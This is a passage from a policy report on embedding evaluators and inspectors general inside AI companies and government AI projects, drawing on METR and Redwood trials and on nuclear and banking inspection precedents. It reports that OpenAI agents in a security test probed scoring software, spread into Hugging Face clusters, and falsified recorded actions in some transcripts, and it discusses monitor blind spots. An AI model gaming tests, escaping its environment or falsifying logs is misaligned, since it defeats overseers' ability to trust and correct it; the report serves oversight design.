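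- infrastructure, such as the monitoring software, the closed environments in which agents run, and unreleased models
- staff, through interviews, meetings and internal messaging channels
- documents, including agents' logs, incident reports and the company's own safety assessments

Evaluators need all three because each can expose errors in the others. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the security tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Someone who read only the percentage would have thought the coverage nearly complete. They might have learned of the gap from a casual conversation with an engineer on the tests.

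Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. If evaluators asked for more, the company would have to provide it or explain why it wouldn't.

An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is easier to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something unexpected. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because companies change their models, tools and monitors so often that findings soon go out of date. A six-week visit once a year would also leave evaluators absent about 88 per cent of the time. If a company will accept only visits, some could be unannounced so that staff cannot prepare for them.

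Companies have reasons to hesitate about letting evaluators in. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and a court may later order the evaluators to hand over their notes. Staff may also censor themselves around them or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators cannot read. An official planning to misuse the AI would have a stronger reason to do the same.

The evaluators could publish nothing, a detailed account of the evidence, or something in between. The paper recommends a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators could state whether the cuts affected their conclusions.

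### Observing, raising an alarm and stopping

An overseer can observe a model's logs, raise an alarm by telling someone with authority that a job looks unlawful, or stop the job. Being able to observe doesn't guarantee being able to raise an alarm. For example, a junior auditor with read-only access may not know whom to call at night.

Charnock and colleagues write mainly about how evaluators would observe and raise an alarm. They suggest that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. At each step, evaluators report to someone else, who may or may not act. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, as far as the press has described them, also give evaluators no power to halt a model.

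An alarm can be enough when the person who receives it wants to fix the problem. During METR's work there, described below, Anthropic repaired one flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it. But OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

Published reports are far too slow to prevent a particular misuse. Suppose a misuse begins at a random point in a quarter and an evaluator notices it at once, but the only warning is the public report on the quarter's last day. Under the exponential model with a mean window of 30 days, the chance that the window is still open when the report appears is about 31 per cent. If an alarm leads someone to act within a day, the chance that it is still open is 97 per cent. Quarterly reports show the public whether a company fixes its weaknesses, but preventing a particular misuse depends on a private call to someone who can act.

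### The trials at Anthropic and OpenAI

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, carried out the earliest trial. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. Some agent activity went unmonitored, and the monitors could miss harmful behaviour that an agent tried to disguise.

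METR (2026) sent Anthropic a 26-page report and gave only some of its own staff a redacted copy. It added more detailed findings to a public report in May. One researcher could not cover everything in three weeks, and METR's published account does not mention any test of whether Anthropic's staff reviewed alerts properly. An IG would also need to know whether they did, because alerts can't prevent anything unless someone reads them.

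A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person, who worked under escort on company devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

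Separately, METR and Redwood sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The researchers could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

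The volume of records was also a problem. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message boards the agents had used. It spent roughly $400,000 on having AI agents do much of the reading, but found the results unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the AI analysts often missed key details or were overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

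Even so, six days inside the company were enough for the researchers to judge that the agents had largely been trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. They estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers reviewed. An investigator who relied only on the transcripts would have had an incomplete and partly false account.

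On 15 October, Anthropic announced a larger arrangement. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Six people can do as much work in two and a half days as one researcher does in three working weeks, so they can follow up many more leads.

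OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest current run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training.

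| Assessment | People on site | Length | Published result by 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | Findings in a wider report in May |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | Broad summary in October |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days | Detailed report in August, with redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | No end date reported | None under the team's name |
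| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | None yet; two reports planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | 6 weeks | None yet |

On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it did not attribute either to the six-person team. The newer and larger arrangements therefore have no public results, and the evidence so far comes from small teams on short visits. Those teams found real flaws each time, which suggests that a permanent team would find more.

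### Who controls the findings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the developer, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Within three days, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

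Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

In earlier work, OpenAI had some control over what outside evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. After the monitoring exercise that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. The evaluators could not say where OpenAI had made cuts.

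Pressure can also influence a report without a formal veto. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. Evaluators who need to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, whereas inspectors general need no invitation because the law gives them access to their agency's records.

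The terms for METR's team at Anthropic are better. Clubic reports that Anthropic has no veto and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that it considers the cuts excessive, but it may not reveal what was cut. METR is the only evaluator at this level. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has more limited access and can publish only with Anthropic's agreement.

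The evaluator's financial ties are a second reason for doubt. Anthropic said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent, but it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. Clubic reported that the two companies each plan to invest at least a billion dollars over five years in this kind of testing. A critical report could damage a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation fee.

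Charnock and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess, and the Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with that advice. Anthropic says that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. METR takes no money from the large AI companies, but it accepts free access to their models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the same AI safety movement.

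An IG's office avoids most of these commercial ties because Congress funds it. A different weakness is that its staff may spend years beside the people they oversee. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators between assignments and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. An IG could do both, though each new arrival would need time to learn the project's systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

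Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR was his job.

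Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He called the stated reason for his dismissal a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three fired employees warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

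OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that the company also alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

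The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. Someone who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe may avoid them all. The problem would be worse in a classified project, because mishandling secrets can be a crime. Its staff would need a written rule, issued before work began, that they may tell the embedded team anything about the project. The law already forbids managers to punish an employee for complaining to an IG, but a written rule would help prevent later arguments about whether a chat in the corridor counted as a complaint.

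### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme that followed as much more restrictive.

The reported terms support that description. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI first, according to the story on Head Topics.

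Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that OpenAI admits METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

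OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It calls this a first phase and says it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, which is more access than most outside testers have had.

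These projects are useful, but they fall short of employee-level access. An employee can usually message a colleague without the company's approval. The approval rule would be especially harmful in a government project, where managers might be least willing to approve conversations with the engineer who has the most to say.

### A government customer's misuse

These evaluators watch the developer. METR's team at Anthropic might discover that an executive had copied a model's weights, that somebody had planted a hidden loyalty in the model during training, or that the company had built a version with fewer safeguards for a government customer. The team would be less likely to discover what the customer then did with the model.

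Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds a few categories of information from METR, including customer data, legally privileged exchanges and the design of the models. Excluding customer data protects the privacy of people and businesses who use Claude. But if the official in the example used Claude through a government contract, his requests about the senator's staff would probably count as customer data, and six evaluators with excellent access to Anthropic could be working there throughout the misuse without seeing any of those requests.

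If the agency ran the model on its own classified network, Anthropic might not have the requests either. Evaluators at the company with clearance could read its contract with the agency, but not the agency's logs.

The last resort in Charnock and colleagues' plan, reporting to a government body, also works less well when the suspects are officials. It relies on the government to restrain a company that has ignored a warning. If officials are the suspects, the report has to reach a part of government that they do not control. An evaluator who found signs of misuse by the Defense Department and reported them to the department could be warning the people responsible.

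So the arrangement would need a second team inside the agency to watch the users. The agency's IG is the obvious candidate to run it. For a project that several departments share, a special IG for AI could run the team.

### What an embedded IG team would need

The team would need security clearances and admission to every restricted part of the project before the project starts. President Bush's surveillance programme ran for ten months before the NSA's IG learned of it, and a legal right of access does not help an IG who does not know what to ask for. In secure US facilities, cleared staff must escort visitors without clearance, so an uncleared investigator would have to interview people with someone from the agency listening. The IG should choose the team, and the head of the project should have no say in which members receive clearance.

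The IG's office would also need a live copy of the logs that the project cannot alter. The project's computers could send each record, as soon as they create it, to a separate store that only the IG's office manages. Each entry can carry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody later changes or deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match.

Such codes reveal whether an entry was changed later, but they cannot prove that it was true when a machine wrote it, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI illustrate. The team should therefore compare at least two records that an agent or official would have to falsify separately, such as the agent's log of what it did and the network's log of which computers it contacted. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems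 could cover up their own misbehaviour.

Nobody could read all these logs as they arrived, so software would have to alert the team to a short list of events that rarely happen in legitimate work and would be serious if improper.

| Event that triggers an alert | What the team would check |
|---|---|
| Someone copies model weights to a computer outside the project | A written authorisation that names the destination |
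| An agent searches for a member of Congress, a judge, a journalist or a candidate, or for their staff | Whether the approval for that job covers that person |
| Someone changes the approved model or switches off a safeguard | Who ordered the change and which jobs have run since |
| Someone starts training a model outside the approved schedule | The purpose, the training data and who supplied it |
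| Someone creates a new administrator account | Whether a second person agreed to it |
| Logs stop, shrink or contradict the network's records | Whether a fault or a person caused the gap |

The second row is the hardest to define. The software would need a list of names, but officials could search for a person without using the name. The list would also be sensitive, since a foreign spy would learn a lot from knowing whose names set off an alarm.

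Somebody has to answer alerts at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on duty at all times takes at least nine staff working 40 hours each, or about ten allowing for holidays and illness. That is more people than METR has at Anthropic, but few for a project that might employ thousands. The team would have to include engineers who can read an agent's log, and the government would be competing with AI companies to hire them.

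Finally, the team would need a direct line outside the project's chain of command. A duty officer who sees an unlawful job should be able to reach the IG within minutes, and the IG should be able to reach the agency head, the Attorney General and cleared members of the intelligence committees the same night. A seven-day letter is too slow, and it goes to the agency head first. In the Ukraine case, Atkinson wrote to the committees directly but did not describe the complaint. Congress could authorise an IG to give the committees the classified details in an emergency, and could name people to receive them at any hour.

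The bar on "program operating responsibilities" probably doesn't prohibit any of this, because watching logs and raising alarms are close to what IGs already do. Approving each use of the model, or halting one, would raise the legal questions about stop power.

### The break-in with a team on duty

Suppose that at 7 p.m. the official tells an AI agent to read messages from the senator's staff, using his approved case on the foreign lobbyist. The agent's first search for a staff member triggers an alert. The duty officer opens the approval, sees that it covers only the lobbyist, and finds eight more searches under the same job number. By 7:20 she has called the IG.

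The team has done in 20 minutes what took Atkinson's office two weeks, but it has only observed and raised an alarm. The agent is still working and may finish copying the messages by 8 p.m. unless the IG can quickly reach someone willing and able to halt it.

A vaguer approval would slow the team down. If the lawyer had approved searches about "foreign influence", the duty officer could not be sure that the official's searches were improper. She might have to ask him to explain them, which would warn him that somebody was watching. He might then stop, or find another way to do the same thing.

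This access also creates security risks. Each person who can read the logs could leak them, and a second copy of the logs gives foreign spies another target. The companies' trials suggest some precautions, such as devices that never leave the building. A separate office should also record the team's searches, because people who can see every request to a powerful model could misuse that access.

The team's biggest weakness is that the people it watches may be able to remove it. The Secretary of Defense might block its review, or the President might dismiss the IG. A law could require the log store to notify the intelligence committees automatically if the feed stopped or the team lost access. The notice would not restore the team, but Congress would learn of the removal the same day and could ask what the project was doing at the time.

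## Have inspectors stationed in nuclear plants and banks prevented harm?

Government inspectors have worked inside American nuclear plants and large banks for decades, and Charnock and colleagues cite both industries as precedents for putting evaluators inside AI companies. The record is mixed. Studies of many banks suggest that closer supervision reduces risk. But overseers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, JPMorgan Chase and Silicon Valley Bank were close to serious problems for months or years without stopping them, even though they often had much of the information they needed.

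### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, began stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1978. It now has about 150 of them, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers about safety concerns. Under an NRC rule, a plant's owner must give the inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees.

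A resident inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and NRC managers, but cannot order the reactor to shut down. The NRC can order a shutdown if a plant is breaching its licence conditions and poses an undue risk to the public, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Residents therefore observe and report problems, much as an embedded IG team would, but they work for an agency that can shut the plant down.

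### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel and its cooling water. Water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes in the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin steel lining, which was never meant to hold the pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had burst and backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

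The damage to the Davis-Besse reactor vessel head probably built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* lists many signs of it.

| Date | Sign or event | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 to May 1999 | Acid deposits clog the building's air coolers, and staff clean them 17 times | Accepted the owner's explanations for the leak |
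| 1999 | Filters in the radiation monitors collect rust | Recorded the rust but did not assess what was corroding |
| April 2000 | Staff report about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits on and around the lid | The senior resident knew of deposits but did not investigate or tell his supervisor |
| February 2001 | Inspectors review how the plant fixes its problems | Saw the deposits on a summary list and chose other items to examine |
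| September 2001 | Few inspectors are using the procedure for checking acid corrosion | Cancelled the procedure |
| December 2001 | The owner asks to postpone a shutdown for inspection | Dropped a planned shutdown order and allowed operation until 16 February |

By the spring of 2000, the resident inspectors knew most or all of the facts that pointed to leaking tubes, but nobody at the NRC put them together. The plant had a leak that nobody could trace, steel was corroding somewhere inside the building, and staff had found acid on the lid in three refuelling shutdowns in a row. The owner blamed leaking joints above the lid, although its own check in 1999 had found no such leaks.

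The senior resident later remembered seeing a report of white crystals, which would have been less worrying. But the plant's report described red-brown deposits, a sign of corroding steel, and included photographs. The year before, he had favourably reviewed the plant's programme for controlling acid corrosion, and he trusted it to deal with the problem. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained on this kind of corrosion.

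The inspectors who visited in February 2001 worked from a list of one-line descriptions, because a plant can produce thousands of problem reports a year. The line for the deposits mentioned a leak of boric acid but not its colour or quantity. An IG's staff could make the same mistake with AI logs if they read only summaries of the alerts.

The plant also received little attention because the NRC considered it a good performer. For about a year starting in November 1998, it had one resident inspector instead of two. NRC staff spent 1,422 hours inspecting it in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 hours at other single-reactor sites in the region.

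By late 2001, the NRC knew that reactors similar to Davis-Besse had cracked tubes, and it asked the owners of such reactors to inspect the tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, then agreed to a delay of 47 days. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance designed for such a decision and had not properly documented its reasons. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet still exceeded the level it generally accepted.

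The NRC did not know about the hole when it agreed to the delay, partly because FirstEnergy had misled it about the lid's condition. The company's staff had video of heavy deposits but showed the agency selected still images in which the tubes were clear. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

Resident inspectors did catch a smaller leak at the same plant. In December 1998, an inspector questioned a plan to repair a valve without removing its insulation. Workers then removed the insulation, found a leak around three-quarters of a joint, and repaired it. The inspection report's summary praised the plant's staff but left out the inspector's part, so successes like this are easy to miss in the public record.

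The hole was found because the NRC, after discoveries at another plant, had asked for the tubes to be inspected. Staff who could compare many reactors had recognised a danger that the people stationed at this one had missed.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required closer examinations of reactor lids, trained inspectors on acid corrosion and changed their guidance. But in 2004 GAO found that more than half of the agency's planned actions were not yet complete. GAO also found that the NRC had no plans to improve how it spotted early signs of declining safety, decided on shutdowns or checked whether its responses to past incidents had worked. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendations on the first two.

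### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors check whether a bank is safe as well as whether it obeys the rules. They need access to internal records because outsiders cannot judge the quality of a bank's loans from its published accounts. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) explains that supervisory agencies have dedicated teams that continuously monitor each of the largest banks. Tarullo is a former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which is also one of the main bank supervisors.

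Supervision is also largely confidential. Publishing a warning could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the failure that supervisors were trying to prevent. But secrecy makes it hard for Congress or the public to tell whether supervisors are doing their jobs. Outsiders usually learn what supervisors did only after a bank fails. If the failure caused a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the supervising agency's IG must investigate. Supervision of a classified AI project would have the same weakness, and misuse of the AI might never cause a public failure that led to a review.

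JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts) that its London traders held. Journalists called one of them the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised the bank, had about 65 examiners on site.

A Senate subcommittee described in 2013 what the OCC's examiners at the bank had missed. In January 2012 the trading office pushed the bank over a limit on its estimated daily losses. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the office's estimate by half. The OCC was notified of both but did not ask why. Managers also said in January that they planned to shrink the portfolio, but it had tripled by the end of March. The bank had left information about the office out of some of its usual reports, and the examiners did not ask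 for it. They learned the size of the positions from newspaper articles in April.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve had clearer signs of trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, and 94 per cent of its deposits had no federal insurance, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. It had also put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, it reported equity (assets minus debts) of $15 billion, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

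The bank still reported capital ratios well above the legal minimum, because the rules let it leave out those losses until it sold the bonds. According to Tarullo, the supervisors focused on how the bank managed its cash needs and paid too little attention to whether it would have enough cash. When the bank's own models gave bad results, its managers changed the models' assumptions, and the supervisors did not respond firmly.

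The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had had years to deal with the bank's weaknesses. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not delivered it by March 2023. On 8 March the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, two days after the announcement.

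Tarullo notes that the public record often does not show whether the delay occurred because the supervisors working on the bank were too patient or because senior officials held them back. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, describes a general reason for slow decisions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisory teams had considerable independence, and many believed that their own bank was better than average. Agencies including the Federal Reserve then added committees to make judgments more consistent, but this also slowed decisions.

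### Four points of failure

Overseers can fail to see a problem, understand it, report it to someone with authority, or act on it. Each of these failures happened in at least one of the three cases.

| Failure | Davis-Besse | JPMorgan Chase | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | The NRC did not see the owner's full video of the lid | The bank left trading data out of its reports | Little evidence of this |
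| Not understanding | Inspectors did not connect the rust in the filters with the lid | Examiners did not question the model that halved the estimated losses | Supervisors did not grasp how much the bonds had lost in value |
| Not escalating | The senior resident did not tell his supervisor about the deposits | Little evidence of this inside the OCC | Unclear from the public record |
| Not acting | The NRC agreed to delay the shutdown | The OCC did not follow up its criticism of the trading office in 2010 | An enforcement agreement was still unfinished after seven months |

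Working on site mainly helps an overseer to see. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of stopping the harm is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. An overseer who sees everything but is no better at the other three steps raises it to only 51 per cent. Improving all four steps to 90 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent.

In an AI project, the IG could reduce some of these risks before an incident. The log store could send every alert about copied model weights to the IG without waiting for a duty officer to decide whether it was serious. An experienced engineer could train the duty officers with invented cases, including some in which the official had a plausible excuse. Neither measure would help if the agency head failed to act on the warning.

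### Evidence from many banks

Failed banks are a biased sample because, as Tarullo points out, there is no public investigation when supervisors rescue a bank from its own mistakes. Hindsight also makes decisions look worse than they may have seemed at the time.

Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would also be misleading. Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so supervision could appear to cause those banks' problems. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in supervision that have little to do with how risky a bank is.

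Each Federal Reserve district pays particular attention to its own largest banks, so two banks of the same size can receive different amounts of attention if only one ranks among the largest in its district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched such banks and found that those receiving more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

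In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a drop in supervision. In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. About three-quarters of its supervisory staff left, and it carried out fewer examinations. Associations in that region then grew faster and took more risk than similar ones elsewhere. The move was unrelated to the associations' finances, so the study is good evidence that the loss of supervision caused the faster growth and greater risk-taking.

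Research summarised in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, also suggests that on-site examinations reveal facts that public data do not. Early intervention can reduce the cost of bank failures, although it can also make banks lend less. According to the slides, the research mostly covers problems that built up slowly.

These studies support putting overseers inside an AI project, but mostly for their effect on everyday conduct. They do not show how often an examiner would catch an official hiding a single unlawful plan.

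Tarullo notes that the Federal Reserve planned in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. If banks respond as the savings associations did in the Dallas case, the harm may not be visible for several years.

### Capture and rotation

Capture occurs when overseers drift towards the interests of the people they oversee, and it can happen without bribery. An inspector may depend on a plant's staff for information, eat lunch with them and hope to work in the industry later. Over time, the inspector may accept their explanations too easily.

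Capture can also happen quickly. David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that replacing inspectors every few years would not be enough to prevent it.

The NRC's IG concluded in December 2002 that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the decision to delay the shutdown of Davis-Besse. NRC managers who worked away from the plant had made that decision, so overseers can give too much weight to a company's interests without being stationed on site. The senior resident's mistake is weaker evidence of capture, because lack of training and misplaced trust explain it well enough. Another untrained inspector might have made the same mistake.

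The NRC has worried about capture from the start, and has described inspectors' objectivity as one of its primary concerns (NRC, 1997). Residents may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. They must disclose existing relationships with its staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities that plant employees attend. They also inspect other plants, which the NRC considers good for their objectivity.

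Some research supports rotating inspectors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Inspectors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had inspected the factory before. Familiarity may have made them more lenient, although returning inspectors may also have persuaded some factories to improve.

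State-chartered banks offer a better test because federal and state examiners inspect them in turn on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners lowered these banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Because both inspected the same banks, differences between banks cannot explain the gap. The study supports alternating between agencies as well as between individual examiners, since two examiners from the same lenient office might overlook the same problems.

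Rotating inspectors can leave a site short of staff or knowledge. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for most of 1999 because the NRC had moved the senior inspector to another site and took a long time to replace him. Rust began to appear in the filters during the same period. At JPMorgan, the New York Fed planned to examine the trading office but never did. The Federal Reserve's IG later found that the New York Fed had lost knowledge of the bank through turnover in its supervisory team.

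An IG could limit this loss by replacing people one at a time. In a team of ten whose members each serve for two years, a new member would arrive about every ten weeks and could work alongside the person leaving. Outside reviewers could also compare the team's decisions with those at other AI projects, which would help counter both capture and blind spots like the residents' at Davis-Besse.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

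Inspectors usually have more time to catch a problem at a reactor than at an AI company. The NRC knew of tests in which leaking acid dissolved about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, the acid would take about 20 months to get through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, long enough for many inspections. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. Banking is somewhat closer to AI, since money can move in hours, but the examinations supervisors rely on can take six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre.

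An AI overseer may also have to inspect a system that keeps changing. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) gives the example of a bank's credit scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for some time. A supervisor could read the scorecard and ask why each factor was there. An AI model is much harder to understand, and its supplier may change it after the supervisor has checked it.

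Banks have established measures of risk, such as the ratio of their capital to their risky assets, but no comparable number shows how likely officials are to misuse an AI model. Such numbers can be falsely reassuring, however, as Silicon Valley Bank's good capital ratios were. Some kinds of AI misuse are also easier to recognise than a weak bank. A duty officer can see that permission to search for one lobbyist does not cover a senator's staff without having to forecast interest rates.

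The people being overseen also have different motives. Nuclear plant owners and bank shareholders may take too many risks to save money, but they share the inspector's interest in avoiding a meltdown or a collapse. An official who uses AI to spy on opponents intends the harm. An overseer therefore has to expect deliberate deception, which makes independent logs more important than they are at a reactor.

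Finally, the NRC's inspectors and the plant's workers have different employers. FirstEnergy could lobby the NRC and mislead its staff, but it could not dismiss them. In a state-run AI project, the IG and the managers would normally work for the same department, and the President could remove both the IG and the department's head.

The government's nuclear weapons sites are a closer comparison. The Energy Department owns them, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate federal agency, stations inspectors at several of them. The board can recommend safety measures, but the Secretary of Energy may reject them with an explanation. In May 2018, the department issued an order restricting the board's access to some facilities, staff and information. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access 19 months later.

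## Who could be given the power to stop an AI decision?

Neither the board that inspects nuclear weapons sites nor the duty officer who watched the AI agent has the power to order a stop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

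Congress could give someone the power to stop an AI decision in at least four ways. The table sketches how each might work in a classified AI project. The seven-day period in the third row comes from US surveillance law, and the other periods are illustrative.

| Design | Decision covered | Time allowed | Emergency exception | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG with a veto | Any use of the model that looks unlawful | 24 hours | The Secretary may proceed, and the IG reviews the use the next day | To the President |
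| Separate board | Training a larger model, or giving a model new uses or access | Days or weeks | Staff may halt work at once, but nobody may skip approval | None, unless Congress changes the law |
| Judge or commissioner | Searches aimed at particular people | Hours to a week | Officials start at once and apply within seven days | To a higher court or chief commissioner |
| Two-person rule | Copying model weights or switching off a safeguard | Minutes | A reserve signatory on call | To the head of the project, who must find another independent signatory |

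### An inspector general with a veto

Congress could let the Defense Department's IG veto unlawful uses of the model. The official would first have to submit his request to the IG, who could refuse it before the agent ran any searches. This would require fewer new institutions than a board, since the IG already has investigators and a right to the records.

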